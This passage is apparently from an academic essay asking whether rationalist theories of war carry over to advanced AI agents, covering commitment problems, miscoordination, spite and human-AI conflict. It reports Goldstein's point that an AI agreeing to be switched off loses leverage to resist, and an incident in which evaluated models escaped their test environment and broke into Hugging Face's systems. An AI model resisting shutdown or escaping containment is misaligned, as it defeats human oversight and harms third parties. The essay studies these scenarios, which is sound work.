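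Bales also doubts that competition will remove every exploitable preference. Companies face strong commercial pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles much or because voting has other advantages.

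Full consistency would also take computing power and development work that could improve an AI in other ways. It would protect only against a narrow kind of exploitation, since people more often exploit others through threats, lies or better information. Bales therefore claims only that pressure will move AI systems closer to consistency, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. That claim would apply better to a model that trades stocks all day than to one that advises on a war once in ten years.

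Human behavior is another reason for caution. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that people don't maximize expected utility and often make no effort to become more rational, although they too could gain from self-improvement. Omohundro could reply that people have limited ability to redesign their own minds, while an AI might be able to rewrite its code.

### Why unbiased agents could still fight

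Even if the first three steps were true, rationalist theories would not necessarily predict peace between AI agents. Clifton asks whether advanced AI agents could overcome Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and the inability to commit. They might exchange copies of themselves for inspection, with each copy reporting back only what the other side needs to know for a deal. To make a treaty credible, they might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But designing such a system could take time that an agent can't spare in a race with a rival. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can do any of this.

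Greater power to make commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose the odds are even and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, so fighting is worth 0.3 to each. Each agent must make a binding demand without knowing the other's, and gets what it demands if the two demands add up to no more than 1. Each expects its rival to demand either 0.4 or 0.5. If an agent demands 0.5, it gets 0.5 in both cases. If it demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 when the rival demands 0.4, but goes to war when the rival demands 0.5. The larger demand is better on average if the agent thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to demand 0.4. If both agents think this, they both demand 0.6 and fight. Clifton calls this miscoordination, and better ways of proving commitments do not by themselves prevent it.

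Clifton also discusses preferences that make conflict more attractive. Suppose the odds of winning a war are even and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If each agent values only its own share, both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If each is spiteful, and values its own share minus half of its rival's, that range shrinks to about 0.47 to 0.53, because each takes some satisfaction in the other's losses. A smaller disagreement about the odds is then enough to prevent a deal. An agent with consistent goals and accurate beliefs can have this kind of spite.

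Goldstein assumes that people and AI systems would act rationally, and calls this a "worst-case scenario" because war between them could occur even if both sides chose their best strategies. Both sides would find it hard to estimate their odds of winning, since no such war has happened and test scores don't translate into chances of victory. Rapid improvement in AI would also shift power and make promises hard to trust. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to let people switch it off, for example, would be less able to resist later demands.

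Goldstein argues that wars between people and AI would also be harder to limit. In his example, each side's payoff is 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can base that expectation on shared limits, such as a border or the protection of civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, which would make it harder to find a limit that applies to both sides.

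However, a bias can make peace easier, as when both sides underrate their own armies. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, because they may assume that AI systems will always be obedient. Unbiased AI agents in a conflict with humans would then still face biased opponents.

The fourth step also treats a group of AI agents as one decision maker. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might govern themselves by combining their preferences through formal rules. Bales's board example shows how three consistent members can produce an inconsistent group, so Powell's doubts about applying findings on individuals to states extend to AI agents.

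### Assuming rational leaders in AI strategy

For now, human leaders would make the main decisions in a crisis involving AI. In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* (2026), Robert Wright criticizes foreign policy experts and AI commentators for trusting those leaders too much, which he calls "rational actorism". He wrote it after OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not known who was responsible.

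Wright imagines someone using a similar AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. In his scenario, officials hostile to China blame Beijing on weak evidence, the president retaliates, and the conflict escalates. When he described this online, the Economist's Washington bureau chief replied that wrongly blaming China was unlikely and that retaliation usually stays limited. A person well known in AI policy replied privately that the American government wouldn't jump to a conclusion. Wright thinks both replies assume a president who appoints capable analysts and listens to them.

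He admits that his theory rests mainly on these two replies, which are weak evidence of what foreign policy experts believe. The experts might also be right, since limited retaliation has precedents. But Wright's doubts about leaders fit Friedman's finding that national security officials are overconfident, and Saunders's account of how advisers' errors go unchallenged under an inexperienced president. His criticism is about the human side of AI strategy, so it would hold even if AI agents were perfectly rational.

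### What follows if the analogy holds or fails

The analogy holds for a bias if ability, practice and selection affect it in AI agents the same way they do in elites. There are four possibilities, depending on whether the analogy holds and whether elites escape the bias.

| Do elites escape the bias? | Does the analogy hold? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Advanced AI agents should escape the bias too. Rationalist theories gain support for both, but either could still fight for rational reasons. |
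| Yes | No | Rationalist theories gain support for human leaders. AI agents need separate tests. |
| No | Yes | More ability, practice and selection should not be expected to free AI agents from the bias. |
| No | No | Elites' failures do not predict those of AI agents, which could be more or less biased than leaders. |

Elites may share some of the biases of laboratory subjects but not others, so an overall judgment about whether elites are rational would be a poor guide to AI agents, even if the analogy between the two held.

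The argument from exploitation could change the prediction in the third row. An AI might repair an inconsistency that politicians keep, because it can examine and change itself in ways they can't. It would have less reason to correct overconfidence, because an overconfident agent can still be fully consistent.

Anyone who would have cited unbiased politicians as a reason to expect unbiased AI agents should treat biased politicians as a reason to doubt that the agents will be unbiased. Someone who rejects the analogy because models learn so differently from people can't use politicians' mistakes to predict those of AI agents, and has to test the agents directly.
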